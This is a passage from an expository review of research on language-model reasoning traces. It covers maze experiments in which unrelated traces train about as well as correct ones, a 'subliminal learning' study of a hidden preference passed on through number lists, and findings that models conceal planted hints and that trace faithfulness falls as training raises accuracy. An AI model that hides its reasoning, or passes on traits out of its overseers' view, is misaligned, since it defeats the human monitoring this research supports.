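| Qwen3-1.7B, puzzles | 97.9 | 94.4 | 95.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, puzzles | 96.5 | 94.4 | 86.2 |

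Models trained on correct traces did better than those trained on incorrect ones in four of the seven comparisons and worse in three. Neither kind of trace reliably beat training without traces. The researchers suspect that the models learned the structure of the traces and ignored their meaning. On the dated facts, however, models trained on incorrect traces still picked the right facts for 57% to 75% of the test questions. That is hard to explain if training had taught them to pick the wrong ones, so the incorrect traces may have contained more useful information than intended.

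Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, ran a cleaner experiment, with models that had never learned a language. The models had to find a path through a maze on a grid of 30 by 30 squares. The traces came from A\*, a standard search program that always explores next the square $n$ with the lowest value of

$$f(n) = g(n) + h(n)$$

where $g(n)$ is the number of steps from the start and $h(n)$ is the distance to the goal if there were no walls. Suppose the start is at (1, 3) and the goal at (2, 5). The square at (1, 4) is one step from the start and at least two from the goal, so $f$ is 3. The trace records it as "create 1 4 c1 c2", and adds a "close" line when the program explores it. A second program can check every line of such a trace, which nobody can do for pages of ordinary English.

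The researchers trained some models on mazes with their own traces, and others on mazes with traces from unrelated mazes. Both groups received the correct path for each maze. A third group received only the mazes and paths. The table gives the percentage of test mazes solved:

| Training mazes | Test mazes | Paths only | Own traces | Unrelated traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without loops | Same kind | 10.0 | 79.9 | 83.3 |
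| Without loops | Long corridors | 0.0 | 54.0 | 52.6 |
| Without loops | Caves | 0.1 | 0.0 | 11.7 |
| With random walls | Same kind | not reported | 56.2 | 89.1 |
| With random walls | Caves | not reported | 62.1 | 95.4 |

Training on traces helped the models greatly, but traces unrelated to the maze usually worked about as well as correct ones, and sometimes much better. The models trained on unrelated traces never wrote a valid trace for the maze they were solving. In a smaller experiment, mixing a few unrelated traces into the correct ones reduced accuracy, but accuracy recovered when nearly all the traces were unrelated. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that the traces' consistency matters more than their correctness.

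The unrelated traces still had the right format and contained some general information about mazes. Writing them also gave the model thousands of extra tokens of computation before it answered. Empty tokens did not help the simulated robots, but nobody tested them in this experiment, so we can't tell which of the three mattered.

These results seem to contradict *Tell me why!*, in which random sentences did not help agents find the odd one out. The rest of the training data differed between the two tasks. Every example in the maze task included a correct path, so the model could learn the task without the trace. In *Tell me why!*, when features were confounded, only the explanation showed which one mattered. A wrong trace probably does little harm if the rest of the example already shows what to learn.

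### Traits passed on through numbers

A model can also learn something from its training data that a reader would not find there. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats, then have it continue lists of random three-digit numbers. A program removes any output containing anything else. A student model trains on the remaining lists without seeing the instruction. When later asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes names the cat.

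Nief and colleagues argue that the effect depends on a particular training method. LoRA, short for "low-rank adaptation", leaves a model's original weights $W_0$ alone and learns a small correction:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

The rank $r$ limits how complex the correction can be, and $\alpha$ sets its size. For a table of 1,000 by 1,000 weights, a correction of rank 8 has 16,000 adjustable numbers instead of a million. Before training, a Qwen model named the wolf in 8.9% of its answers. After training on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves, it did so in 1.0% of answers at rank 2, 50.4% at rank 32 and 22.0% at rank 256. Training all the weights eliminated the effect across the animals tested.

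How often the model named the wolf also depended on the prompt. During training, each list of numbers followed the model's standard opening instruction, which identifies it as Qwen. When the researchers left out this instruction in the test, the rank-32 model named the wolf only 12.9% of the time. When they used an instruction that mentioned ChatGPT in both training and testing, the rank-8 model named the wolf 97.9% of the time.

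The effect is fragile, but it can be very strong under the right conditions. It is uncertain whether it is only an artefact of LoRA, because Cloud and colleagues also found it in OpenAI's models, and OpenAI does not publish how its training service works. The effect is an extreme case for the claim about people and agents. The student learned from outputs alone, but it learned a trait unrelated to the task, and a person who read every list could not have noticed it.

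### Whether models should reason in readable text

Bhambri and colleagues conclude that developers should use reasoning traces only to improve performance and should produce explanations for people separately. Some developers already do something similar. According to *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025), OpenAI's production models show users a summary instead of the trace.

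*State over Tokens* (2025) gives a theoretical reason why reasoning text can be useful to a model but hard for people to follow. A language model computes each token in a separate cycle, and the text so far carries the results of one cycle into the next. The trace is therefore a kind of working memory. It consists of English words, but the model may not use them with their English meanings.

There is also a case for keeping traces readable. *Stop Anthropomorphizing* itself mentions a public appeal by other researchers for developers to preserve some interpretability so that people can monitor what models do. An explanation produced separately may be unrelated to how the model reached its answer. In the exam study, for example, a different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the one-sided arguments after R1 had answered, yet people rated them the most helpful for understanding how the AI had reached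 its answer.

A trace does at least affect the answer. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) reports that hints inserted into the reasoning of three models reliably changed their answers across 45,000 samples. When asked about the hints' influence, the models generally did not acknowledge it. Reading the trace could therefore have revealed an influence that the models' later explanations generally left out.

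A readable trace can leave out something that affected the answer, and training can make it less accurate. Valmeekam and colleagues trained their maze models further, rewarding only correct paths. One model went from solving 56.2% of mazes to 89.1%, but the share of its solved mazes with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. Anyone checking the model by its traces would have been misled more often as it improved.

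The two sides have different readers in mind. A student with a physics question wants to know whether the answer is right, and arguments for and against it may help more than pages of reasoning. An engineer who suspects that a model has followed a planted hint needs the text the model used, even if it is tedious to read. A developer can provide both the arguments and the trace, unless making the trace readable lowers accuracy too much. Bhambri and colleagues' experiment did not measure that loss, because their readable traces differed from R1's in content as well as style. A fairer test would be to rewrite R1's traces in clear prose without dropping any of the comparisons, train models on both versions, and plant errors in each to see which version helps people find them.
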